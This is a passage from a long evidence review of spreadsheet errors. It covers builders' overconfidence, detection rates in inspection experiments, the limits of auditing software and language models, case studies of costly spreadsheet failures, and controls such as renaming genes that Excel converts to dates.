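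The same interviews also contain evidence against this explanation. Most builders could quickly see that a formula was wrong once the researchers pointed it out, which suggests that they hadn't noticed before. Powell and colleagues also had the impression that the most important spreadsheets weren't the best, as they should have been if builders were sensibly matching their effort to the stakes. A nearly perfect spreadsheet scheduled the staff of a medical practice, where a mistake would have been obvious and done little harm, while error-prone ones at a financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions. However, the researchers didn't measure the stakes.

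The interviews can't settle the matter, because they came after the audit. A person who has just been shown a mistake may sincerely believe that they half knew about it. A better study would first ask builders to list the flaws they knew of, estimate how far off the main results might be, and say how large an error would change a decision. Auditors would then examine the spreadsheets. If builders are reasonably tolerant, most of the errors should be on their lists or fall within their stated margins. If they are overconfident, the audit should find errors they hadn't listed, some large enough to matter by the builders' own standard. It would also help to record what builders do after they learn of an error, since someone who rushes to correct a figure and resend it was not tolerating the error.

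Until someone runs that study, the most plausible view is that both things happen, often in the same spreadsheet. People knowingly leave small flaws and miss other errors, and when they judge the result close enough, they consider only the flaws they know about.

Tolerating errors also causes problems when other people use the tool. McGill cites a 1996 study by Hall in which only 17% of the spreadsheets were solely for the builder's own use. The builder may know that a figure is rough, but a colleague who receives it in a report probably doesn't.

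### Who asks for a review?

People stop looking for errors when they feel confident that few are left, so an overconfident builder stops too soon. Thorne and Ball point out that overconfidence undermines even good testing methods, because people who are sure of their work see no need to use them. Most of the builders whom Powell and colleagues interviewed did no testing as such. In an unpublished study that Panko describes, developers said they didn't see how their spreadsheets could contain an error after they had spent "so much time" testing them. When asked whether that meant 20% to 40% of their working time, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

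Nobody has shown that overconfidence is the main cause of this neglect. The builders in Powell's interviews most often blamed time pressure for the state of their spreadsheets, and Panko's experiment did not measure whether the warned students would test more in future. In interviews by Caulkins and colleagues about spreadsheets in decision-making, a significant minority thought ad hoc checking was enough because the "human in the loop" would spot any gross error. Experiments have tested how well people detect errors.

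Whatever the cause, an organisation can't rely on builders to ask for help with the tools that need it. Suppose a firm had employed the 35 students who each built the forecast alone, and reviewed a spreadsheet only if its builder thought an error more likely than not. The students' estimates of the chance of an error averaged 18%, so at most 12 of them can have put it above 50%. Even if all 12 of their spreadsheets were faulty, the firm would have passed at least 18 of the 30 faulty spreadsheets without a review. The manufacturer APEX had a rule much like this in 1981, applying its standards only to systems that their users considered critical.

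## How many errors does checking find?

Panko reports that people inspecting a spreadsheet alone found an average of about 60% of its errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them, since builders typically get at least 95% of cells right.

Researchers usually measure detection with a seeded-error experiment. They plant a known number of errors in a correct spreadsheet and ask people to inspect it, which means reading every formula for mistakes. The share of the planted errors that people find is their detection rate.

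### One person working alone

Galletta and colleagues at Pittsburgh ran two of the early experiments on finding spreadsheet errors. In the first, in 1993, 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students found 56% of the errors on average (Panko 2007, *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*). The accountants did slightly better than the students. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more errors. In the second experiment, 113 MBA students missed about half of the errors. Nobody in either experiment found them all. Powell and colleagues note that people in the second experiment who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the resulting numbers.

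The average depends heavily on which errors the researcher plants. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces results from Warren Anderson's 2004 thesis, which tested 65 people with an average of nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience. On average, they found 37% of the 15 planted errors. (Panko's later survey counts 14 errors.) Seven of the errors were each found by fewer than 40% of participants, three were each found by fewer than 10%, and 42% of participants missed the easiest one.

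People also miss errors they don't think they are supposed to look for. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet, four of them clerical mistakes such as misspellings. Their 34 students corrected 11% of the clerical mistakes, and their 13 professionals corrected 17%. In an earlier experiment with almost the same spreadsheet, students were warned about spelling errors and found 66%.

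Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 72% of the errors overall, compared with 58% for the students, and took less time. This conflicts with Galletta's finding that experience made no difference. Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta's participants may have misjudged their own expertise, but 13 professionals are too few to settle the question. The 72% is a correction rate, so it understates how many errors the professionals noticed. For example, 38% of them repaired a formula that pointed to the wrong cell on another sheet, while another 46% noticed the problem but fixed it wrongly.

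Planted errors may also differ from real ones, since researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 44 of the slow-cooker income forecasts that students had built in an earlier experiment. The forecasts contained 97 accidental errors. Other students, each inspecting one forecast, found 54 of them (56%). The results of experiments with planted errors therefore seem about right for people working alone.

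### Why three people find more

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The groups only combined their members' lists. No group found an error that all three members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had already found.

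Bishop and McDaid got almost the same result without any meetings. They combined the results of the students who had worked alone into every possible group of three and counted the errors that at least one of the three had corrected, which averaged 81%.

If each of three people independently has the same chance p of finding an error, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)³. At p = 63%, that is 95%, well above the 83% that Panko's groups achieved. The formula overestimates because some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the three people tend to miss the same ones.

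The same formula helps explain why teams gain most on difficult errors. A team can't do much better than an individual on an error that 90% of people find. If 40% of people find an error, a team of three has a 78% chance of finding it. Panko says that almost all of the gain comes from the types of error that individuals find hardest to detect. Teams help much less with errors that hardly anyone sees. Only 2% of Anderson's participants found a planted year-2000 date problem, so a team of three would have had about a 6% chance of finding it.

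These results suggest that an organisation could skip the meeting and have three people send in separate lists. Someone would still have to decide which of the reported errors were real.

### Can software do the checking?

Spreadsheet auditing programs help in two main ways. Automatic tests flag cells that meet a warning condition, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell. Maps show which cells hold labels, numbers, original formulas and copied formulas, so a cell that breaks the pattern stands out.

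Early tests with planted errors were encouraging. In a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara, the two best programs caught 84% and 80% of 17 errors. However, Nixon had planted the errors, run most of the programs and judged whether they had succeeded. In Anderson's results, 11 programs caught an average of 27% of errors, compared with 37% for people, and the programs did well on different errors than people did.

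| Planted error (Anderson) | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula covers an incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |

The programs did far worse on real errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run Excel's built-in error check and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, on the 44 income forecasts. The students knew where every error was and credited the programs for any flag that was even slightly likely to help an inspector. They credited five flags for the 97 errors, all from the same student. The paper's figure of 0.52% divides those five flags by 970 opportunities (97 errors, five students and two programs). Divided by the 97 errors alone, the five flags come to about 5%, still less than a tenth of the share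 that people found.

Aurigemma and Panko attribute the failure mainly to the kind of error. They classed 84% of the errors as planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong idea before typing anything. For example, a bid that pays one worker instead of two can have entirely consistent formulas. The program has no information about the crew's actual size, so it can't flag the mistake. People also found planning errors harder to detect, catching 48% of them compared with 69% of errors made while entering a correct plan.

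Powell and colleagues found the opposite in 50 working spreadsheets. Their auditors found 483 mistakes, 44% of them with maps, another 37% with automatic tests, and only 18% by reading the remaining formulas. Excluding hard-coded numbers, which software spots easily, raises the share found by reading only to about 20%, so those numbers don't explain the difference.

The order of work explains part of this split. The auditors ran the software first, so reading could only find the errors that were left. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that reading first would have changed the split. The percentages are also shares of the errors that the auditors found, so they leave out any planning error that both the software and the reader missed.

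Still, the software may really have been more useful on those spreadsheets. Aurigemma and Panko tested only flags, while Powell's auditors got most of their help from maps. Maps show where a pattern breaks, and working spreadsheets have many patterns because most of their formulas are copies, whereas a student's two-year forecast has few. The two studies are therefore compatible if software is good at finding broken patterns but often misses mistakes in reasoning.

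In Powell's audits, 90% of Spreadsheet Professional's flags pointed to cells with no error, and its tests missed 64% of the cells that were wrong. Some tests were much more accurate. When the program flagged a reference to a blank cell, the auditors found a wrong reference 90% of the time. False alarms waste time, and they can lead to new errors if people believe them. Galletta and colleagues found in 2005 that students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they often accepted its bad advice.

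*Auditing spreadsheets: With or without a tool?* (Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with eight auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm. The auditors had just seen a presentation of PerfectXL, an unfinished program made by a company that Hermans had founded. Five liked its maps and three liked its risk warnings. One assumed that a sheet the program coloured green would be correct, which is dangerous because the software misses most planning errors. The researchers did not measure detection rates. They left to future work an experiment in which similar auditors would check the same spreadsheets, one group with the software and one without.

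Language models could in principle do better than older software, because they can read a description of the task as well as the formulas. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 models on a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. They found between 2 and 12 errors each, and 8 on average. In a second set of formulas, which classified triangles, no model detected that two returned the wrong side. These models are now more than a year old.

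*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) set a much harder test, with 100 faulty business workbooks averaging 21 sheets each. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the affected cells on average and fully repaired 12% of the workbooks. These scores measure repair and count every cell an error affects, so they aren't comparable with human detection rates. They also predate the current AI models. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) with 77%, but that benchmark tests building financial models, so it doesn't show how many errors the newer AI models would find in someone else's workbook.

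### Your own work, haste and missing parts

Few builders fixed the errors in their own spreadsheets when Panko asked them to check. After the wall experiment, Panko returned the students' models and gave them 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors, but didn't tell them whether their models had any. Of the 19 students with faulty models, three corrected them and 12 changed nothing. One student's model went from two errors to three.

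This 16% success rate is far below the usual 60%, and Panko suspected that students missed their errors because of the same thinking that had produced them. But the experiment had no comparison group of students checking someone else's work. The comparison with planted errors is also unfair to builders, because they have usually already corrected the mistakes they can see. Panko later cited proofreading research that doesn't support the common belief that people are worse at catching their own errors, except for omissions and misunderstandings of the situation. Most of the errors in the wall problem were omissions. A second reader is therefore most valuable when the builder has misunderstood the task or forgotten part of it.

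People also seem to miss more errors when they inspect quickly, though the best evidence comes from software. In one set of industrial inspections that Panko cites, inspectors reading 150 lines of code an hour found errors in 3.7% of lines, while those reading 750 lines an hour found them in 0.8%. Nobody knew the total number of errors, so these figures aren't detection rates, and inspectors may have read faster when the code had fewer errors. For spreadsheets, Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that their participants selected. The number of cells a person inspected accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Careful people probably inspect more cells and also read them better, so the number of cells inspected may not explain all of that variation by itself.

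Reviewers' attention also fades, so Panko's papers recommend stopping after one or two hours and reading no more than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour. Nobody has established equivalent limits for formulas.

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect because a missing item leaves nothing to inspect. In an experiment by Teo and Lee-Partridge, which Powell and colleagues cite, people detected mechanical errors most easily, then logic errors, then omissions. In Allwood's study of students solving statistics problems, omissions were uncommon at first but made up a disproportionate share of the errors that remained at the end.

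Anderson's results appear to contradict this, since the error people found most often was a formula that left out a variable. But that formula was still on the sheet, where a reader could compare it with its label and the figures around it. When a builder forgets an entire cost, the sheet may have no row for it and no formula that looks incomplete.

An inspector has to know what the spreadsheet was supposed to contain to find such an error. Formal inspection of software therefore starts with a meeting in which the author takes the inspectors through the requirements and the code. Powell's auditors had no such meeting for the 50 spreadsheets they audited, and Aurigemma and Panko think this made planning errors harder to find.

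### Is a thorough inspection too expensive?

Estimates of how long an inspection takes vary widely. Powell's auditors averaged 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, including time spent recording errors, and the researchers concluded that an effective audit could take 5 to 10 hours. Aurigemma and Panko cite 25 to 75 hours for spreadsheets of moderate size at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam. They put commercial inspections at about 50 hours per person for a team of three to five, or 150 to 250 hours total.

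Much of the variation comes from size, measured in distinct formulas because an inspector can check copies quickly. The students in the 1999 experiment took about 45 minutes to inspect roughly 20 distinct formulas, according to Panko's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). The median spreadsheet in Powell's audit had between 105 and 193, depending on which program counted them. At the students' pace, one person would need four to seven hours to inspect it, and three people each inspecting all of it would need 12 to 22 hours in total. The largest spreadsheet had at least 1,685 distinct formulas, which would take each inspector more than 60 hours.

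Suppose a spreadsheet has 150 distinct formulas and 2% of them are wrong, or three on average. If errors are independent and equally easy to find, the chance that at least one remains is 95% with no inspection, 70% after one person inspects it and 40% after a team of three does. The team removes most of the errors but still leaves a substantial risk. Software companies inspect and test in several rounds for this reason, though each round has to find errors that the last one missed.

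Spending twenty hours of staff time to check an important spreadsheet, such as one that sets a bid or a tax payment, seems easy to justify. Panko recommends spending 25% to 40% of development time on testing. Many spreadsheet users call this impractical, which amounts to saying that the result isn't worth half a week of someone's time, and that is sometimes true.

The objection is much stronger when applied to every spreadsheet a company owns. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations. Even at Powell's 3.25 hours each, auditing them all would take one person about 125 years of full-time work. An organisation can thoroughly inspect only a small fraction of its spreadsheets, so it has to choose which ones.

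## Which mistakes do serious harm, and how do they come to light?

An organisation that can inspect only a few of its spreadsheets should choose the ones where a mistake would cost the most, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most mistakes. In their follow-up audit of 25 working spreadsheets, Powell and colleagues found one with 44 errors, none of which changed a figure by more than about $217,000. Another had only seven errors, but one of them changed a figure by $110.5 million.

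### What the errors did to the results

The spreadsheets came from volunteers at two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers separately audited each spreadsheet, then pooled their findings. When the builder confirmed that a formula was wrong, the researchers corrected it and recorded the change in the most important figure that depended on it.

Of the 117 confirmed errors, 47 changed no figure, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Some of the 47 could have produced wrong figures as soon as someone changed an input and the two values were no longer equal.

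The other 70 errors ranged from trivial to huge. Twelve affected percentages and 58 affected amounts, 24 of them by less than $10,000. Powell and colleagues could work out the relative size of 66 errors. Of these, 47 changed a figure by less than 10% and four changed one by more than 100%.

| Spreadsheet | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a figure | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large firm A, first example | 7 | 3 | $110.5 million |
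| Very large firm B | 11 | 7 | $74.0 million |
| Very large firm A, second example | 6 | 5 | $32.1 million |
| College, first example | 22 | 12 | $13.4 million |
| College, second example | 44 | 27 | $0.2 million |

The three largest changes came from the two biggest firms, whose spreadsheets handle very large sums. In the spreadsheet with the $74 million error, no error changed a figure by more than 16%. The money at stake depended more on what a spreadsheet calculated than on how many errors it had.

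Fourteen of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors or only harmless ones. In six of the other 11, the largest error changed a figure by more than $10 million. The researchers didn't trace the figures into decisions, so a $110 million change in a cell isn't evidence of a $110 million loss. They also had to judge which end result mattered most, because many spreadsheets produced hundreds or thousands. Few builders thought the errors made their spreadsheet useless.

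Powell and colleagues suggest that devastating errors are rare, but 25 spreadsheets are too few to show how rare. If one spreadsheet in 20 had a devastating error, a random sample of 25 would contain none of these spreadsheets 28% of the time (0.95^25). At one in 20, a company with 10,000 spreadsheets would have about 500 with devastating errors.

The sample may also make spreadsheets look better than they are, although Powell and colleagues call it representative. Each volunteer chose which spreadsheet to submit, and people are unlikely to volunteer their worst work. The instructions also asked for a recent spreadsheet that the builder understood well. The auditors had no practical way to check the input data, and they couldn't tell from a spreadsheet whether it solved the right problem. They thought mistakes in framing a problem or using a model might be the most consequential.

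### From a wrong figure to a bad decision

In *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) asked 25 executives and 20 senior managers or analysts who used spreadsheets at work what happened after a figure was wrong. The interviewees came from businesses, government and non-profit organisations. The researchers found most of them through personal and institutional contacts, and nearly three-quarters worked in one region.

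All but one of the 45 had come across spreadsheet errors. The most common kind was inaccurate data, which 76% mentioned, followed by errors inherited from a reused spreadsheet, at 49%. One large non-profit calculated return on investment with a faulty worksheet for several years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

Most interviewees could describe a case in which an error had led directly to a loss or a bad decision, although Caulkins and colleagues don't give an exact count. Some had seen managers lose their jobs over poor checking. Of the 44 whose views were clear, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences of errors. Of the other 19, nine didn't use spreadsheets for important decisions, and ten did but weren't particularly worried. Nobody suggested that bad decisions were anywhere near as common as researchers have found faulty spreadsheets to be.

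The interviewees had two main explanations for this. Some trusted experienced people to notice a wildly wrong figure, and assumed that a small error would rarely change a decision. Others pointed out that a spreadsheet is only one source of information. A financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision", with the rest left to human judgement.

The second explanation is more convincing than the first. Nearly all interviewees (96%) relied on what some called a sniff test, a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. But managers know only about the errors that somebody caught, so they can't judge from experience how many got past the test. Builders have the same problem when they judge their own accuracy. One analyst admitted finding a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board.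 A formula pointing to a blank cell had removed a significant part of the analysis, and the result had already passed many sniff tests.

The interviews are therefore good evidence that spreadsheet errors sometimes cause bad decisions, but weak evidence of how often. In a few organisations, human judgement offered no protection because the spreadsheet's output led directly to action, such as generating bills. One health insurer automatically paid out too much because the unit for counting prescription pills had changed in a database but not in the spreadsheet that used it. Such cases were exceptions among the spreadsheets that Caulkins and colleagues heard about, but the accounts clerk's invoice agent works in the same way.

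At least eight interviewees said that important spreadsheets sometimes got less review than ordinary ones. Senior executives worked alone on one-off analyses for big decisions. Few people were allowed to see confidential spreadsheets, and urgent decisions left little time for checking. This fits Powell and colleagues' impression that more important spreadsheets weren't of higher quality. It also suggests that carelessness isn't the only reason for weak review, because important decisions are often secret or urgent.

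### What 121 public failures have in common

The interviews were anonymous, so nobody can follow up the cases. Publicly reported failures offer more detail. Thorne and Collins started from an archive of 101 "horror stories" from 1995 to early 2024, kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, a society of researchers and practitioners. They added 28 more recent cases, then removed duplicates, cases with no confirmed spreadsheet and a few other unsuitable entries, which left 121. They used ChatGPT to propose broad groupings, then checked the cases by hand and refined the groupings into 12 categories.

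| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic errors | 35 | Election officials in Putney, London, announced a total that was missing 6,558 votes |
| Data entry | 19 | A mistyped date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million |
| Data handling, such as copying and sorting | 17 | A cut-and-paste slip in binding bids cost the power company TransAlta $24 million |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 | Blackpool's hospitals published a file that still held thousands of employees' personal data |
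| Governance and overdependence | 10 | Credit Suisse paid a £5.6 million fine after relying too heavily on complex trading spreadsheets |
| Size limits and automatic conversion | 6 | About 16,000 Covid test results went missing in the UK for a week |
| Deliberate manipulation | 6 | A trader at the US bank Allfirst hid $691 million in losses |
| Poor design | 5 | A scoring workbook made every trainee anaesthetist in Wales "unappointable" |
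| Unclassified | 5 | A South African power company made a 1.5 billion rand error in calculating a fine |
| Wrong file shared | 3 | A school in Hull sent parents a spreadsheet about its new intake |
| Broken links | 2 | A bad link caused a $6 million error |
| Security attack | 1 | Attackers used a spreadsheet to deliver malicious software |

The top three categories contain 71 of the 121 cases (59%), and all three appear in every period that Thorne and Collins examined. These are ordinary slips, much like the ones students make in experiments. The mistakes themselves don't explain why these 71 cases made the news when many similar ones did not.

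Thorne and Collins also count 32 cases in categories where no figure needs to be wrong: hidden data, wrongly shared files, size limits and conversions, governance failures and the security attack. This number probably overstates how often harm occurred without a wrong figure, because it includes every case in those categories. For example, the governance category includes a city that misstated its budget deficit, and the missing Covid results made the official figures wrong. The 15 cases of hidden data or wrongly shared files are much better examples of harm without a wrong figure. Checking every formula in those files would not have prevented the harm.

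Hidden-data cases rose from one of 16 incidents in 1995–2009 to eight of 42 in 2020–2026. Some of that rise may reflect changes in which incidents get reported, and four of the eight were among the cases that Thorne and Collins added to the archive.

The archive can't show how common any of these failures are. A mistake enters it only if someone discovers it, traces it to a spreadsheet and makes it public. Thorne and Collins acknowledge that severe incidents are therefore overrepresented and that near misses and internal corrections are mostly missing. Public bodies are probably overrepresented too, because they publish their budgets and answer requests for information, while private companies can usually fix mistakes quietly.

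### How the mistakes came to light

Some organisations found their mistakes through routine recalculation or reconciliation, in which they compared a tool's output with a figure obtained independently. In November 1994, Fidelity Investments forecast that its Magellan Fund, the largest mutual fund in the United States, would pay $4.32 a share at year-end. An accountant had entered a $1.3 billion loss without its minus sign, which made the estimate of the fund's gains $2.6 billion too high. According to Deseret News' *Fidelity says calculation error means no dividend for investors* (1994), Fidelity found the error about a month later "in the normal recalculation". It had to withdraw the forecast it had given to about three million shareholders, but it hadn't yet paid them anything.

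Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency trading platform, took much longer to find a much simpler mistake. The company owed an Australian customer a A$100 refund, according to Private Law Theory's *Restitution of mistaken payments, again* (2024). Someone entered the customer's account number in the payment amount field, and the company sent A$10.5 million. A compliance officer told a court that the mistake involved records kept in Excel, Blockworks' *Crypto.com Sent User $6.6M Due to Excel Bungle, Court Hears* reports. The company sent the money in May 2021 and noticed the mistake only after an end-of-year audit, seven months later.

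Newstalk ZB's *Melbourne sisters sued after spending $11.7m accidentally transferred into bank account* reports that the judge found the delay in noticing the mistake extraordinary. By then, some of the money had been spent on a house, and Crypto.com had to sue to recover it. Comparing the refunds paid each month with the refunds owed would have revealed the mistake within weeks.

A trader at Allfirst persuaded a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile his paperwork. His fraud lasted four years and came to light when someone noticed that the reconciliation had stopped.

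Outsiders can find mistakes that the builders missed, if they can get the file. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, economists at Harvard, reported much slower growth in countries whose public debt was above 90% of GDP. Many governments used this result to defend spending cuts. Three other researchers, Herndon, Ash and Pollin, obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula for an average left out five countries. The error became public in 2013. The three researchers also disputed other parts of the method.

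Outsiders are especially useful when they have a reason to look for mistakes. A public manager told Caulkins and colleagues that the first release of the annual budget always contained errors, and that unions and other groups helped correct them by combing through the budget for their own purposes. Most company spreadsheets never get this scrutiny because nobody outside the company sees them.

In other cases, people found the mistake by investigating the damage. The best-known example is JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses, known as the London Whale affair. A risk model divided by the sum of some figures instead of their average. With two figures, this would halve the result, so the model made the bank's positions look safer than they were. JPMorgan described the problem in a January 2013 report on the losses, and said that staff had maintained the model by manual copying and pasting and that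 the bank had approved it under pressure.

The bank was both the builder and the harmed party, so it had good reason to investigate. People who gain from a mistake have less reason to report it. A shifted row in an Excel file caused California to send Sutter County about $105 million for education in 2026 instead of $25 million. The county noticed and returned the excess, but an organisation can't count on recipients to do that. In a South African pension fund, an error in an actuary's spreadsheet system reportedly caused overpayments to departing members for several years before the dispute reached a regulator. The invoice agent might have the same problem, since a supplier who is wrongly refused payment will complain quickly, while one who is paid twice may not.

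Even people harmed by a mistake may not notice it if they don't know what the right figure is. Taxpayers in Gallatin County, Montana, overpaid by $8.5 million because of a spreadsheet error. A household can see that its tax bill has gone up, but it can't easily tell that the county calculated the rate wrongly.

Other mistakes come to light by chance, as with the analyst who found the blank cell on the night of the board presentation. Such discoveries suggest that the other routes missed similar mistakes that nobody happened to find. The archive contains only mistakes that someone found, so it probably understates how long mistakes stay hidden.

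The longest delay among the main cases here was eight years. An error in a design spreadsheet gave the wrong ventilation specification for a new children's hospital in Edinburgh. The error had no visible effect while the hospital was only a plan, but the completed building turned out to be unsafe to open, and fixing it cost £16 million. The case shows that a spreadsheet can be wrong for years before anything depends on the faulty part. Thorne and Collins do not record who found the error.

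Leaks of personal data differ in that they can do harm as soon as someone else opens the file. In 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request by publishing a spreadsheet with a tab that listed the names, ranks and locations of all 10,799 officers and civilian staff. The press called it a gold mine for terrorists. A year earlier, hidden rows in a spreadsheet from the UK's Ministry of Defence had exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants for resettlement.

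Thorne and Collins do not record who discovered either leak or how long it took. They report that a court order kept the Afghan leak secret for nearly two years while the government ran a covert resettlement programme for people at risk, at a reported cost of hundreds of millions of pounds or more. Unlike a wrong total, a leak cannot be fully corrected once it is found. Blackpool's hospital file was online for ten months, and removing it could not delete any copies people had already made.

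### Why similar slips have such different consequences

Thorne and Collins argue that the main difference between an ordinary spreadsheet error and a disaster is the spreadsheet's criticality, meaning how much depends on its output, whatever its size. In one of their two examples, a £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to profit warnings and the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. In the other, a spreadsheet error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of about $330,000 in unexpected revenue, which eased a budget shortfall.

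The argument is plausible, but the archive can't prove it. Nearly every case in it had some public consequence, so there is no comparison group of equally critical spreadsheets whose errors did no harm. Powell and colleagues' audit suggests that such spreadsheets exist. The tax calculations they audited at the financial firm were critical and error-prone, but they reported no disaster. A mistake in a more critical spreadsheet can do more harm, but how much it does depends on what happens after it is made.

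The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether someone can still stop or reverse the result. Fidelity withdrew its forecast before paying anyone, but TransAlta couldn't withdraw its bids, so a similarly simple slip cost it $24 million. This difference also explains why the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed saw fewer bad decisions than faulty spreadsheets. A manager who treats a figure as one piece of evidence among several can still reach the right decision, whereas a payment system pays whatever amount is entered.

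The harm also depends on a mistake's reach, meaning the number of people, payments or later calculations it affects before someone stops it. One faulty upload caused the city of Austin, Texas, to overpay 675 employees in 2026. The Northern Ireland police published a single file that identified more than ten thousand people. Reach has little to do with how hard the mistake was to make or how complicated the spreadsheet was.

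When a tool runs repeatedly, a mistake's reach also grows the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose a payment tool makes 200 payments a month, and a faulty rule overpays 5% of them by £300 each, so the firm loses £3,000 a month. If someone spots the mistake in the monthly accounts, the total loss is about £3,000, but if nobody notices until a year-end audit, it could be £36,000.

This is why an independent comparison matters. Thorne and Collins conclude that many of their cases lacked basic checks, such as whether subtotals match the final total or whether a result agrees with another source. The archive alone is weak evidence that such checks work, since a mistake that reconciliation catches early rarely becomes news. The individual cases are more persuasive. At Crypto.com, someone with no expertise could have seen that a A$10.5 million payment didn't match a A$100 refund by comparing the two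 numbers.

Comparing a figure with another catches an error only if the two are independent. If Fidelity had compared its forecast with a second spreadsheet that used the same loss without its minus sign, the two would have agreed. In some of the worst cases, there was no figure to compare. Checking every total in the Northern Ireland police's spreadsheet would not have stopped them from publishing the names.

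## Which controls reduced the harm from user-built tools?

Researchers, regulators and accountants have proposed dozens of controls for user-built tools, but few people have measured whether they reduced errors or harm. The evidence varies widely between controls.

| Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|
| Experiments with a known answer | Inspection by one person or several; building in groups; warning builders how often others fail; asking for example data instead of formulas |
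| Use in real organisations, with some figures or reports from afterwards | Publicity about corrupted gene names; renaming the genes; the UK Information Commissioner's warning about spreadsheets; a safer default in Microsoft Power Apps |
| Recommendations and rules, with individual cases at most | Inventories; named owners; control of changes and versions; reconciliation; company, bank and government programmes; replacing a critical spreadsheet |

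Inspection by several people did best in the experiments, which are the most rigorous evidence. But participants in an experiment do what the researcher asks, whereas people in an office may ignore a control or never hear of it. The second group of controls is therefore the most useful for judging what happens in practice, though its measurements are rougher.

### Gene names and Excel

Geneticists refer to genes by short symbols, and Excel converts some of them to dates without notifying the user. For example, SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Researchers described the problem in 2004 and explained how to avoid it.

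Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, scanned the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then opened every suspect file by hand. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) had at least one corrupted gene name. The rate was 13.8% in *BMC Bioinformatics*, the journal that had published a warning about these errors in 2004.

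The 2016 study got a lot of attention online and in the technology press. To see whether the attention had helped, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, scanned genomics papers published from 2014 to 2020. They found corrupted gene names in 30.9% of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists.

The difference between 19.6% and 30.9% doesn't show that the rate rose, because the second study covered many more journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, which is how a spreadsheet stores dates internally. Those numbers accounted for 15.7% of a sample of affected files, so leaving them out would lower the rate to roughly 26%. The different mix of journals probably explains much of the remaining gap.

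Comparing years within the second study is fairer because it used the same method throughout. The rate was 31.0% for 2014–2016 and 30.8% for 2017–2020, so the publicity made no measurable difference.

The HGNC, the committee that approves names for human genes, had also tried advice. According to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), it publicised how to change Excel's settings but realised that it couldn't reach everyone who keeps gene lists in Excel. During 2019 it instead renamed 27 genes, including SEPT1, which became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1, which became MARCHF1. The committee needed several rounds of consultation first because scientists who published on those genes had mixed views.

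Renaming is a stronger control than advice because it works even for people who have never heard of the problem. Excel doesn't convert the new name SEPTIN1 to a date. But renaming protects only the renamed genes, and only in files that use the new names. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded gene names from hundreds of other animals, plants and microbes into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them. Conversions also depend on the language of the user's copy of Excel. In a few papers, the human gene AGO2 had been changed to 2 August, probably because the researchers used Spanish, Italian or Portuguese versions.

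A small check in 2022 found no sign of improvement. In *Gene Updater*, Koh, Ooi and colleagues (2022) examined files that eleven journals had published that June and found dates in 28 of the 81 that contained gene symbols (34.6%). The comparable per-file rate in the earlier study was 23% for 2020. The sample is too small and lopsided to show that things got worse, because 41 of the 81 files came from *Nature Communications*, which already had an above-average error rate. The check was also an early test of the renaming, as Koh and colleagues note that most published data sets of this kind still used the old names.

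In October 2023, Microsoft gave Excel users a way to switch off the conversion. As Fifadra explains in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, users have to open the settings and choose which conversions to disable, and the option has no effect while a macro (a stored series of commands) is running. Someone who doesn't know about the problem won't look for the setting, and the HGNC's advice failed for the same reason. Koh and colleagues' figures predate the option, so they don't measure its effect.

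Other spreadsheet programs also changed their default behaviour, though not always for the better. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets did not alter gene names, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. Abeysooriya and colleagues later retested both programs and found the reverse. A geneticist who had moved to Google Sheets because of the first study would have lost the protection, probably without noticing.

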